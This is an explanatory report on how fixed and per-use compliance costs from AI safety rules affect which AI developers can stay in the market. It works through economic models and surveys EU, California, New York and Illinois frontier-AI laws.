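# Fixed and per-use compliance costs, and which AI developers can survive regulation

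## What compliance costs are and who pays them

A compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends to obey a rule. Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can create fixed costs or costs that grow with use. Suppose one law requires an outside audit of every AI model before release. The auditors do much the same work and charge much the same fee whether the model goes on to have a thousand users or a billion. Suppose a second law requires a filter, which is software that checks every message to and from the model and blocks the harmful ones. The filter uses computing power each time it runs, so its cost rises with every exchange. A developer with few customers pays little for the filter but may struggle to afford the audit. For a developer with a billion users, the audit is a tiny share of spending, while the filter may be one of its larger safety expenses.

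### Fixed costs, per-use costs and mixtures

The audit is a *fixed compliance cost*, which stays the same however much people use the product. It is also a *per-model cost*, because the developer pays again for each new model. A developer pays a *per-company cost* once, or once a year, however many models it has. An example is the cost of publishing the framework on catastrophic risks that California requires. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls this one of the key requirements of the state's law. The filter is a *per-use cost*, which grows with the number of queries, users or tokens, the fragments of words in which AI companies measure text.

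A company with *m* models that handles *q* exchanges in a year therefore pays

*C* = *K* + *A* × *m* + *c* × *q*

where *K* is the per-company cost, *A* the cost for each model and *c* the cost for each exchange. Dividing by *q* gives the compliance cost per exchange, *c* + (*K* + *A* × *m*)/*q*, and the second term shrinks as volume grows. Take some invented figures: *K* is $1 million, *A* is $500,000 and *c* is a fiftieth of a cent. A startup with one model and 10 million exchanges a year pays $1,502,000, about 15 cents an exchange, and all but $2,000 of that is fixed. A large developer with four models and 100 billion exchanges pays $23 million, about 0.023 cents an exchange, and $20 million of that is per-use cost.

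Many duties have both fixed and per-use costs. Even a filter, the standard example of a per-use cost, has a fixed cost because someone has to build, tune and test it before it can check any messages. Similarly, a company that must report incidents first sets up a reporting line and trains staff, then spends a little on each case. For a small developer, set-up is most of the cost, so the duty works much like a fixed cost. A developer can sometimes avoid this by renting a ready-made filter, which turns most of the set-up cost into a price per use.

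Critics of regulation often assume that compliance costs are fixed. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the example of a $2 million burden, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion and 20% for a startup with revenue of $10 million. Those percentages are right if both firms pay $2 million. But if the burden were the cost of running a filter on each use, and revenue rose in proportion to use, both firms would pay the same percentage.

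Official cost estimates seldom show whether a cost is fixed or per-use. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for officials who assess EU laws, sorts direct compliance costs into adjustment costs (changing how the business works), administrative costs (reporting, labelling, record-keeping) and charges (fees, levies and taxes). It also separates one-off costs from recurrent ones, but a recurrent cost can still be fixed, as with a yearly audit. The manual mentions fixed and variable costs only in a footnote, as categories used in fields such as accounting. Charges can be either fixed or per-use. In the manual's example, 2,500 enterprises each pay a €500 licence fee twice a year, a per-company cost that raises €2.5 million a year. A government could raise the same amount from the AI industry with a small levy on each query.

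### How a model reaches its users

Where a compliance cost arises depends on who does what between training and use. A developer first collects and cleans data, then *pre-trains* the model. An algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. Finally, the developer combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a *system*. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models. An audit of the kind described above examines the model, but filters are part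 of the system, so whoever runs the system has to run them.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total is the model's *training compute*, and several laws use it to define which models they cover. Training compute doesn't measure how many people will later use the model, and two models with the same training compute can differ a thousandfold in users and revenue.

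After training, the developer chooses how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and give customers access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send queries and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run it. This choice affects who pays to run the model. In the economic model of *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the original developer faces a fixed cost of production, while the companies that adopt an open model host it themselves and pay the running costs. A developer that hosts its model can also monitor use, update safeguards and cut off abusers, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. The developer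 of an open-weight model can therefore pay for an audit before release but can't run a filter on other people's computers afterward.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) maps the whole AI supply chain, from chip and data suppliers to the final user. Four roles in this chain matter most for compliance costs.

| Role | What the firm does | Costs a rule is likely to create |
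|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides how to release it | Per-company and per-model: safety policy, evaluations, audit |
| Fine-tuner | Trains another firm's model further, usually on a small dataset | Per-model, if the law counts the altered model as a new one |
| Host | Runs a model, its own or another's, on its computers for users | Per-use: filtering, logging, watching for misuse |
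| Application builder | Puts a model inside a product, such as a customer-service chatbot | Fixed for each product: testing and documentation |

One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops models, serves them to the public and runs a store for other people's applications. Many other developers only fine-tune existing models. In early 2025 Williams and colleagues counted over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, and many seemed to be modified versions of earlier ones. They also report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Any per-model duty therefore depends heavily on what counts as "a model". If a developer spent $20 million on training, a fine-tuner could adapt the result for under $200,000, and a $500,000 audit of the new version would cost more than two and a half times as much as the fine-tuning.

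*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that if lawmakers put every duty on one party, that party would be liable for things outside its knowledge and control, because users know best what they will do with an AI system but may not know about flaws that arose earlier in the supply chain. The EU's AI Act splits duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems built on them, and deployers, the organisations that use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that a system provider then depends on the model developer's assurances about how the model behaves. Getting that information is part of the cost of compliance.

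A firm that a law regulates may pass its compliance costs on to customers. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost that reaches customers as a higher price. The European Commission notes that officials can usually calculate a regulatory charge easily, but that it is harder to predict who will bear it because that depends on how customers react to a price rise. An application builder that buys access through an API may pay for its supplier's filter through higher prices, even if the law places no duty on the builder.

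### What a rule adds to existing costs

The cost of a rule is its *incremental cost*, meaning the total cost of the required work minus what the firm would have spent on it anyway. A law requiring a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities adds no testing cost if the developer already runs those tests. OECD guidance for officials (2014) gives the example of a rule that makes firms file a report monthly instead of quarterly. If 1,000 firms are affected and each report costs $200, the firms spend $2.4 million a year on reporting. They were already spending $800,000, so the rule costs them $1.6 million a year.

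In AI the gap between total and incremental cost can be much wider than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, when most such work was still voluntary. When Anthropic endorsed the California law, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Anthropic was arguing for the bill, so it had a reason to call the requirements light. But it had already published its own safety policy, and for a company in that position the new expense comes mostly from legal review, reporting deadlines and the risk of fines.

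A competitor that has no such policy and no testing team pays nearly the whole cost. The same duty can therefore add very different expenses for two firms of equal size, even when the total cost of meeting it is the same. Opponents of a rule may describe this as a burden that established firms place on newcomers. Supporters may reply that the newcomer was saving money by skipping safety work, and that the rule only ends that saving. Both descriptions can be true of the same firm, and it has to pay the same amount either way.

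What a firm "would have done anyway" also changes with its circumstances. A developer that tests its models voluntarily can cut the tests when money runs short or a rival is about to release something better, but not once the law requires them. The incremental cost may therefore be close to zero in a good year and close to the full cost of the tests in a bad one, when the firm's survival is in doubt.

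Rules often make firms buy equipment earlier than they had planned. In these cases, the OECD advises officials to report both the full price and the smaller net cost. The full price may be the key figure when businesses find it hard to raise capital. For example, a startup might plan to buy better security hardware after its next funding round. A rule that requires the hardware now adds little to the startup's costs over five years, but the startup has to pay the full price before it raises the money.

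### Three senses of survival

"Survival" can mean that a company stays in business, keeps developing frontier models (the most capable ones), or keeps supplying a particular country. A rule can end one of these without affecting the others.

Inflection AI, an American startup, shows how a company can survive after leaving the frontier of AI development. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). Inflection continued to exist without most of the people who had built its models. Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra treat these deals as a matter for competition authorities, not as an effect of safety rules, but a developer that could not afford a new fixed cost might well leave the frontier in the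 same way, and a count of bankruptcies would not include it. Large companies can also stop developing models and remain large, as Meta could because its revenue comes mainly from advertising.

A developer of any size has reason to leave a country where compliance costs more than it earns there. Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in a small country after the costs of serving its users there, and the country introduces an audit that costs $5 million a year. The developer would lose money by staying, so it leaves, and its business elsewhere continues as before. A per-use cost would seldom have this effect, because a developer with few users there would pay little. It would drive the developer out only if it exceeded what the developer earned on each exchange.

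The form of a compliance cost may affect which developers stay in the market, even when the safety gain is the same. Imagine five developers that handle a trillion exchanges a year between them, and two rules that prevent the same amount of harm and cost the industry $50 million each. The first rule costs every developer $10 million, and the second costs a two-hundredth of a cent per exchange. Under the second rule, a developer with 1% of the exchanges pays $500,000 and one with 60% pays $30 million. Whether either rule drives a developer out depends on how much money the developer has left after covering the cost of serving its customers. In the model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), extra variable costs make deploying AI less worthwhile, whereas a fixed cost common to all suppliers doesn't affect the choice between them unless it is large enough to make one drop out. Lawmakers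 can't always choose freely between the two forms, because an audit, which is a fixed cost, can reveal a dangerous ability before release, while a filter, which is a per-use cost, can only block some uses of that ability afterwards.

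## How fixed and per-use costs change who can stay in the market

A developer's profit for a year is

profit = (*p* − *s* − *c*) × *q* − (*G* + *K* + *A* × *m*)

where *p* is the price of a million tokens, *s* the computing cost of serving them, *c* the per-use compliance cost and *q* the number of units of a million tokens sold. *K* and *A* × *m* are again the per-company and per-model compliance costs. *G* covers every other fixed cost, such as research staff and training. The first bracket is the *contribution margin*, the part of each sale that can go towards fixed costs. Setting profit to zero gives the *break-even scale*, the smallest volume at which the developer covers all its costs:

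break-even volume = (*G* + *K* + *A* × *m*) / (*p* − *s* − *c*)

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, spends $6 on serving them and has $40 million a year in other fixed costs. It breaks even at 10 trillion tokens a year. A $10 million annual audit raises its fixed costs to $50 million and its break-even point to 12.5 trillion tokens. A filter costing 80 cents per million tokens also raises break-even to 12.5 trillion, because it cuts the margin from $4 to $3.20. At that volume the audit and the filter cost the same, but a rival selling 100 trillion tokens a year pays $10 million for the audit and $80 million for the filter.

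A developer can cover a fixed cost by selling more. In this example, each dollar of sales leaves 40 cents, so $25 million of extra revenue pays for the audit. Growth helps less with a per-use cost, which rises with sales. If the filter cost $3.60 per million tokens, the developer would need to sell 100 trillion tokens to break even, and above $4 it would lose money on every sale.

### The same $40 million, divided two ways

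Four firms have revenues of $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. One rule costs each firm $10 million, or $40 million in total. Another rule has the same total cost, but each firm's share is proportional to its revenue.

| Revenue | Flat cost | Share of revenue | Proportional cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% | $36 million | 0.36% |
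| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $3.6 million | 0.36% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 10% | $360,000 | 0.36% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 100% | $36,000 | 0.36% |

If each firm keeps 15% of its revenue after all other costs, the smallest has $1.5 million and can't pay the flat cost. The firm with $100 million in revenue can pay it and keep $5 million, but if it kept only 8% of its revenue after other costs, it would have to leave too. All four firms can afford the proportional cost. The largest pays $26 million more under the proportional cost than under the flat one, so it has reason to prefer the flat cost even if it doesn't care what happens to the others.

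An industry average can hide this difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It reports that the law's effect on firms' data storage raised their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, but also that uniform duties burden small firms more. Both findings can be true, since the flat cost in the table is only 0.36% of the four firms' combined revenue but takes everything the smallest firm earns.

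### Cheap models and thin margins

In practice, a filter's cost depends on how much computing it uses, so it is proportional to revenue only if all developers charge the same price. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares two models that performed similarly on some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3.00 per million input tokens and Qwen 3.5-35B at $0.10. A filter that cost 5 cents per million tokens would add less than 2% to the first price and 50% to the second.

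Qwen comes from Alibaba, a very large company. A startup selling a specialised legal model at $30 per million tokens would hardly notice the same cost. Per-use costs therefore put cheap models at a disadvantage, whoever makes them, especially when margins are thin. Dubach puts OpenAI's adjusted gross margin at 33% in 2025, down from 40%. A seller with a 33% margin on a 20-cent price has 6.6 cents left from each million tokens, and a 5-cent filter takes about three quarters of that. With a 20% margin, the seller has 4 cents left and loses a cent on every million tokens unless it can raise its price. Korinek and Vipra noted that many observers in late 2024 thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs.

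### Frequent releases and small models

The total burden of a per-model cost depends on how many models a developer sells. If two developers each earn $12 million a year, one from a general model and the other from twelve specialised models, an audit costing $500,000 per model takes about 4% of the first developer's revenue and half of the second's. The second could merge its models into one, but its customers may have bought them because they were small and specialised.

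A fixed audit cost per model adds up if the law treats each update as a new model. Korinek and Vipra count seven updates that OpenAI released in the 20 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Auditing each one at $500,000 would have cost $3.5 million, which OpenAI could easily have paid. A startup with the same release schedule might have had to release updates less often.

A higher cost per release gives a developer reason to release less often. Suppose that a release costs $2 million and that a model's revenue falls steadily with age, so that a year-old model earns $16 million a year less than a new one would. A developer that releases every *T* years spends $2 million/*T* a year on releases and loses an average of $8 million × *T* a year because its model is ageing. The total is lowest when *T* is half a year. If each release also requires a $6 million audit, the cost per release rises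 to $8 million and the best interval becomes a full year. In general, the best interval grows with the square root of the cost per release, so quadrupling the cost halves the number of releases.

### Costs that a firm can't recover

A cost is *sunk* once the firm has paid it and can't get the money back by leaving. Sunk costs matter to a firm deciding whether to enter but not to one deciding whether to stay. For example, a developer that has spent $50 million training a model and now expects to earn only $20 million from it after serving costs will still release it, because the $50 million is gone either way. An unexpected $25 million audit would stop the release. If the developer had known about the audit beforehand, it might never have spent the $50 million.

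The timing of a fixed cost therefore affects who bears it. Existing firms have already paid a one-off cost that a newcomer still faces, whereas a yearly cost gives both a reason to leave each year. Unprofitable firms can still take a long time to leave. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research by the economist Lieberman, who found that unprofitable American chemical producers mostly stayed in markets away from the Gulf Coast. On the Gulf Coast, stronger price competition seems to have pushed old and inefficient plants out sooner.

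Sunk costs are a bigger obstacle to entry when returns are uncertain. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates a "full" cost of entry that allows for risk, and finds that under reasonable assumptions, this is far larger than the direct outlay. A developer takes this kind of risk when it pays for an audit before release, because it doesn't yet know whether anyone will buy the model. If one model in four succeeds, the successful one has to earn back four audit fees. A per-use cost carries little of this risk, since a model that nobody uses costs almost nothing to filter.

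### How many developers a market can hold

When some developers leave, those that remain can sell more or charge more, so how many survive depends on how they compete. A standard way to study this is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and total sales determine the price. If firms can enter freely, they keep joining until one more would lose money.

Let the price be *a* minus total sales, where *a* is the most that any customer would pay. Selling one more unit earns a firm its margin on that unit but lowers the price of all the *q* units it already sells, so the firm expands until its margin equals *q*. With *N* identical firms, each sells (*a* − *s* − *c*)/(*N* + 1) and earns the square of that amount before fixed costs. Firms enter as long as this covers the fixed cost *F*, which gives

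*N* = (*a* − *s* − *c*)/√*F* − 1, rounded down.

If *a* − *s* is 10 and *F* is 1, the market holds nine firms. An added compliance cost that totals 1 for each firm that stays can be either fixed (*F* = 2) or per-use (*c* = 1). The last row of the table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly.

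| | No rule | Fixed cost | Per-use cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Total sales | 9 | 8.57 | 8 |
| Price above serving cost | 1 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 1,111 | 1,667 | 1,250 |

The fixed cost removes more firms, but the per-use cost leaves customers paying more, partly because the eight firms left under the per-use cost pay 8 in total, while the six left under the fixed cost pay 6. However, a per-use cost of 0.73, which also raises 6, still leaves eight firms and a price 1.76 above serving cost. A government would therefore choose the per-use cost if it wanted many developers and the fixed cost if it wanted cheap AI. The nine firms in the first column make zero profit, so any new cost would remove at least one of them. This makes the comparison between six and eight more informative than the fall from nine.

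In this example compliance doubles each firm's fixed costs, but the increase would be much smaller at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A $1 million audit would raise that fixed cost by less than 1%, and *N* + 1 would fall by about 0.4%. For fine-tuners with fixed costs of $200,000 each, the same audit would multiply those costs by six and reduce the number of firms in a market of nine to three.

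The effect of per-use costs also depends on how customers respond to prices. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, models free entry when customers spend a fixed total, *S*, whatever the price. The number of firms is then √(*S*/*F*), where *F* is each firm's fixed cost, so the cost of each unit has no effect on it. With *S* at 100 and *F* at 1, there are ten firms. Doubling the fixed cost reduces that to about seven. Adding a per-use cost doesn't change the number, because customers buy less at the higher price but spend the same total. Businesses with a set budget for AI may behave roughly like this, while customers who can easily do without AI are closer to the first model.

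### Firms of different sizes, and who pays

Whether a cost is fixed or per-use matters more when developers differ in size. Let *a* be 10 again, and suppose three developers have serving costs of 0, 1 and 2 per unit and existing fixed costs of 0.5 each. The developer with the lowest serving cost sells the most. One rule costs each developer a fixed 2, and the other costs 1 per unit sold. If all three stayed in the market, either rule would cost them 6 combined.

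| | No rule | Fixed cost of 2 | Per-use cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3.25 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Largest developer's profit | 10.06 | 10.94 | 8.50 |
| Middle developer's profit | 4.56 | 4.61 | 3.50 |
| Smallest developer's profit | 1.06 | leaves | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 3,772 | 5,125 | 3,889 |

All three firms survive under the per-use cost, but the smallest loses over half its profit and its market share falls from 18.5% to 16.7%. Under the fixed cost, the smallest firm leaves the market, and the other two earn more profit than they did without the rule, even though each pays 2 for compliance.

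A per-use cost makes each sale more expensive to supply, so firms raise their prices at once. With linear demand and no exits, *N* firms pass on *N*/(*N* + 1) of the cost, which is 75% with three firms and 90% with nine. With Sheldon's customers, ten firms pass on 111%, so the price rises by more than the cost. A fixed cost doesn't change a firm's most profitable price, so it reaches customers only if a competitor leaves or never enters. A developer that says it will pass on the cost of an audit is implying either that it could already have charged more or that it expects less competition.

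Pass-through is harder to predict along a supply chain. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* models a government subsidy that covers part of an application builder's spending on each use of an AI model. In some conditions, the developer responds by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and making its model less open, so the builder pays more than before. The paper doesn't study per-use compliance costs, but a developer could also respond to those by changing both its fee and its model's openness.

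### Training as a fixed cost that firms choose

The models above treat *F* as given, but in AI the largest fixed cost is training, and developers decide how much to spend on it. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) builds a theory on this difference. Technology sets *exogenous* sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. As a market grows, it has room for more such factories and can become less concentrated. Other sunk costs are *endogenous*, meaning that firms choose them to beat one another, typically by spending on advertising or research. A bigger market makes winning more valuable, so firms spend more, and the market may stay concentrated however large it gets.

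In Sheldon's formula, if *S* grows a hundredfold and *F* stays the same, the number of firms grows tenfold. If firms' spending raises *F* a hundredfold too, the number doesn't change. Sutton compared these predictions with twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996), Robinson and Chiang found support for most of them, including the prediction that market growth lowers the minimum level of concentration faster where sunk costs are exogenous.

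Frontier AI looks like an endogenous case. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They argue that this shrinks the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether it or the spending would grow faster. Training costs also hadn't kept out every latecomer. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money can still enter.

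A flat audit fee is an exogenous cost. If it stays at $10 million while frontier developers' revenues and training budgets multiply, it matters less to them each year, but it still matters to developers whose revenue isn't growing.

A per-use cost lowers the margin on each sale, and with it the return on making a model slightly better, so developers may spend less on training. Lower margins push firms out, but lower research spending leaves each firm with less to recover, so the effect on the number of firms is uncertain (Symeonidis, *Price Competition and Market Structure*, 1999).

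Symeonidis studied a 1956 British law that led firms across much of manufacturing to abandon their price agreements. Margins came under pressure, and in industries with exogenous sunk costs the five largest firms' share of the market rose by about 6 percentage points. The effect seemed no weaker in industries that spent heavily on research. This is good evidence that thinner margins can drive firms out even when those firms are free to cut research. The effect on AI may be smaller, because AI developers could pass part of a per-use cost on to customers, while the British firms faced tougher price competition.

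### Raising rivals' costs

Because the surviving developers in the three-firm example gain from the fixed cost, they might lobby for it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, first analyzed this strategy formally. They compare it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it can profit even if none of them leave, because competitors with higher costs sell less and let it charge more. They give regulation as one example, since a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

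Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the price as given. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than it raises its own average cost. The price rise depends on the dominant firm's market share, how sharply customers cut back when prices rise, and how readily the small firms expand. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, and a 1% higher price reduces purchases by 1% and leads the small firms to offer 2% more. Then a rule that adds 10 cents to the small firms' cost per unit lets the dominant firm charge about 4.4 cents more. If the dominant firm already runs an efficient filter and the rule costs it only 2 cents a unit, it gains 2.4 cents on each sale, but if the rule costs it 10 cents too, it loses 5.6 cents.

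A per-use duty can therefore also favour an incumbent, but normally only if it costs the incumbent less than its competitors. Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even if it pays as much as its competitors or more, and even if it is less efficient than the firms that leave. It profits when its gain from having one fewer competitor exceeds its own share of the cost. The paper proves that every Cournot model has a level of fixed cost at which this happens. If one of the nine firms in the earlier example could choose the level, it would raise everyone's fixed cost to just over 11.1. No second firm could then cover its costs, and the remaining firm would make a profit of 13.9.

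Hviid and Olczak assume in their proof that the firm promoting the rule will stay in the market and that its competitors know this. They also assume that the firm can influence the rule, which may be true of a large developer with a lobbying budget. They treat compliance costs as typically independent of output, so their result applies to audits and published safety policies but not to filters, whose cost rises with use.

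### What an incumbent's support shows

People often infer from large AI companies' support for a rule that its purpose is to exclude competitors. The R Street Institute cites OpenAI's 2023 testimony to Congress in favour of licensing AI. It also cites Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that called for federal rules while spending $2.9 million on lobbying that year. The institute calls this "rational business strategy rather than conspiracy", and accepts that such companies can sincerely want to protect consumers while protecting their own position.

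The theory shows that an incumbent can gain from a costly rule, so its willingness to pay doesn't prove that it is acting in the public interest. Hviid and Olczak advise regulators to keep this in mind when firms seem to argue against their own interests. But an incumbent's support for a rule is weak evidence that it wants to exclude competitors if incumbents would often support harmless rules too. They may already do what the rule requires, fear that a careless competitor's accident would damage the whole industry, or believe that the danger is real.

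Suppose incumbents support 90% of rules meant to exclude competitors, and an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular rule is one of these. If incumbents also support 60% of other rules, their support for this one raises the observer's estimate to only 27%. If they support just 10% of other rules, the estimate rises to 69%. Critics who infer a motive from support alone are assuming something close to the second case.

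A large developer's motive is easier to infer from the exemptions and types of cost it supports. An incumbent that wants to exclude small competitors should resist exempting them, because an exemption would defeat that purpose. It should also prefer fixed duties to per-use ones. In the three-firm example, the largest developer gains 0.88 from the fixed cost and loses 1.56 from the per-use cost. A large developer that accepts an exemption for small firms, or asks for a filtering duty that costs it more per sale than it costs its competitors, is probably not trying to exclude them.

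A rule's motive and its effect are also separate questions. Lawmakers may pass a rule for good reasons that some of its supporters don't share, and a rule that nobody meant as a barrier can still drive firms out. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) proposes judging effects in competition cases by whether a firm's conduct puts rivals at a large enough cost disadvantage for the firm to raise its own price. An AI rule that removes developers with 1% of sales between them probably wouldn't meet that test, since prices would hardly change. The effect on prices could be larger if one of those developers would otherwise have grown as fast as xAI did.

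## What current AI rules require, sorted by what drives the cost

Most of the duties lawmakers have written for frontier AI impose fixed costs. A developer has to publish a safety policy and report on each new model, and in Illinois it will soon have to pay for a yearly audit. Rules whose cost grows with use, such as labelling generated images or keeping logs, mostly come from other laws or other parts of the same law. They often fall on the firm that runs an AI system, which may not be the firm that trained the model.

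Some duties are *event-driven*, meaning they cost money only when something happens. Examples are reporting an accident and complying with an order to take a model off the market.

| Rule | Duty | Cost driver | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, summary of training data | Per-model | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
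| | Copyright policy | Per-company | Same |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluation and risk reduction | Per-model, plus per-use if the developer filters exchanges | Same |
| | Reports on serious incidents | Event-driven | Same |
| EU AI Act, generated content | Machine-readable marks, notices on deepfakes | Per-use after set-up | Applies since August 2026, with a short grace period for older systems |
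| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logging | Per-use after set-up | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each model; incident reports | Per-company; per-model; event-driven | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | Same | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same, plus a yearly audit and a state fee | Audit and fee are per-company | Signed; fee from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |
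| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Reminders to minors, response to suicidal users | Per-use after set-up | In force since January 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Framework, model reports, licensed verifiers | Per-company and per-model | Discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, verifier's reports | Per-company | Introduced in July 2026; in committee in September |
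| | Emergency suspension of a model | Event-driven; cost depends on lost sales | Same |
| Anthropic's framework | Tests, risk reports, outside evaluator, security | Per-model and per-company | Proposal |
| Amodei's November plan | Evaluators inside labs, waiting period | Per-company and per-model | Proposal |

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. For each model, a developer has to write technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, but one policy can serve all its models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents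 and protect the models from theft. The evaluation has to include attacking the model as a hostile user would. A developer repeats the evaluation for each model, but much of its security spending protects the whole company.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what they involve. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to work out its own way to comply and defend it to the regulator, which is also a fixed cost. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes one framework for the company and then sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

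Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for AI models by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering changes and imposing fines. This did not change the work needed to comply, but developers that had put it off now risked a fine.

A week earlier, on 27 July, a regulation amending the AI Act had entered into force. A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists its main effects as delayed enforcement, lighter requirements for some businesses and further bans. The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes,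 calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The regulation also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The delay also changed the mix of costs. It postponed the Act's logging rules, whose cost grows with use, but not the duties on models, which have mostly fixed costs.

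### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 was the first American law to require safety frameworks from frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois's governor signed a third law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two. All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

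The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes both per-company and per-model costs. The per-company costs come from requiring a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, by default, to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. The report on each model is a per-model cost that depends on the developer's revenue. A developer below the law's revenue threshold has to publish only seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

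A developer must produce a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers say in their frameworks how they decide which changes count as substantial. A developer that updates its model every few months may therefore need fewer reports than it has releases.

The Illinois audit is a per-company cost. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A company with twelve models needs only one audit a year, although the auditor will probably charge more when there are more reports to check.

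Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, worries about the quality of these audits. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed standards, so auditors may compete to cause companies the least trouble. If Bullock is right, this competition will make the audits cheap but less useful.

The cost of complying with the framework requirement also depends on how much a company chooses to promise. Bullock reports that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices in general terms, while its competitors typically publish much more. A small developer could keep its costs down by copying xAI's approach.

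Illinois also charges each large developer a "pro rata share" of the state's costs of administering the law. It's unclear from the text whether that share depends on revenue or just on the number of developers. If the state spent $5 million a year and divided it equally among five developers, each would pay $1 million. If one left, the other four would pay $1.25 million each. If the state divided the costs by revenue instead, developers with more revenue would pay more.

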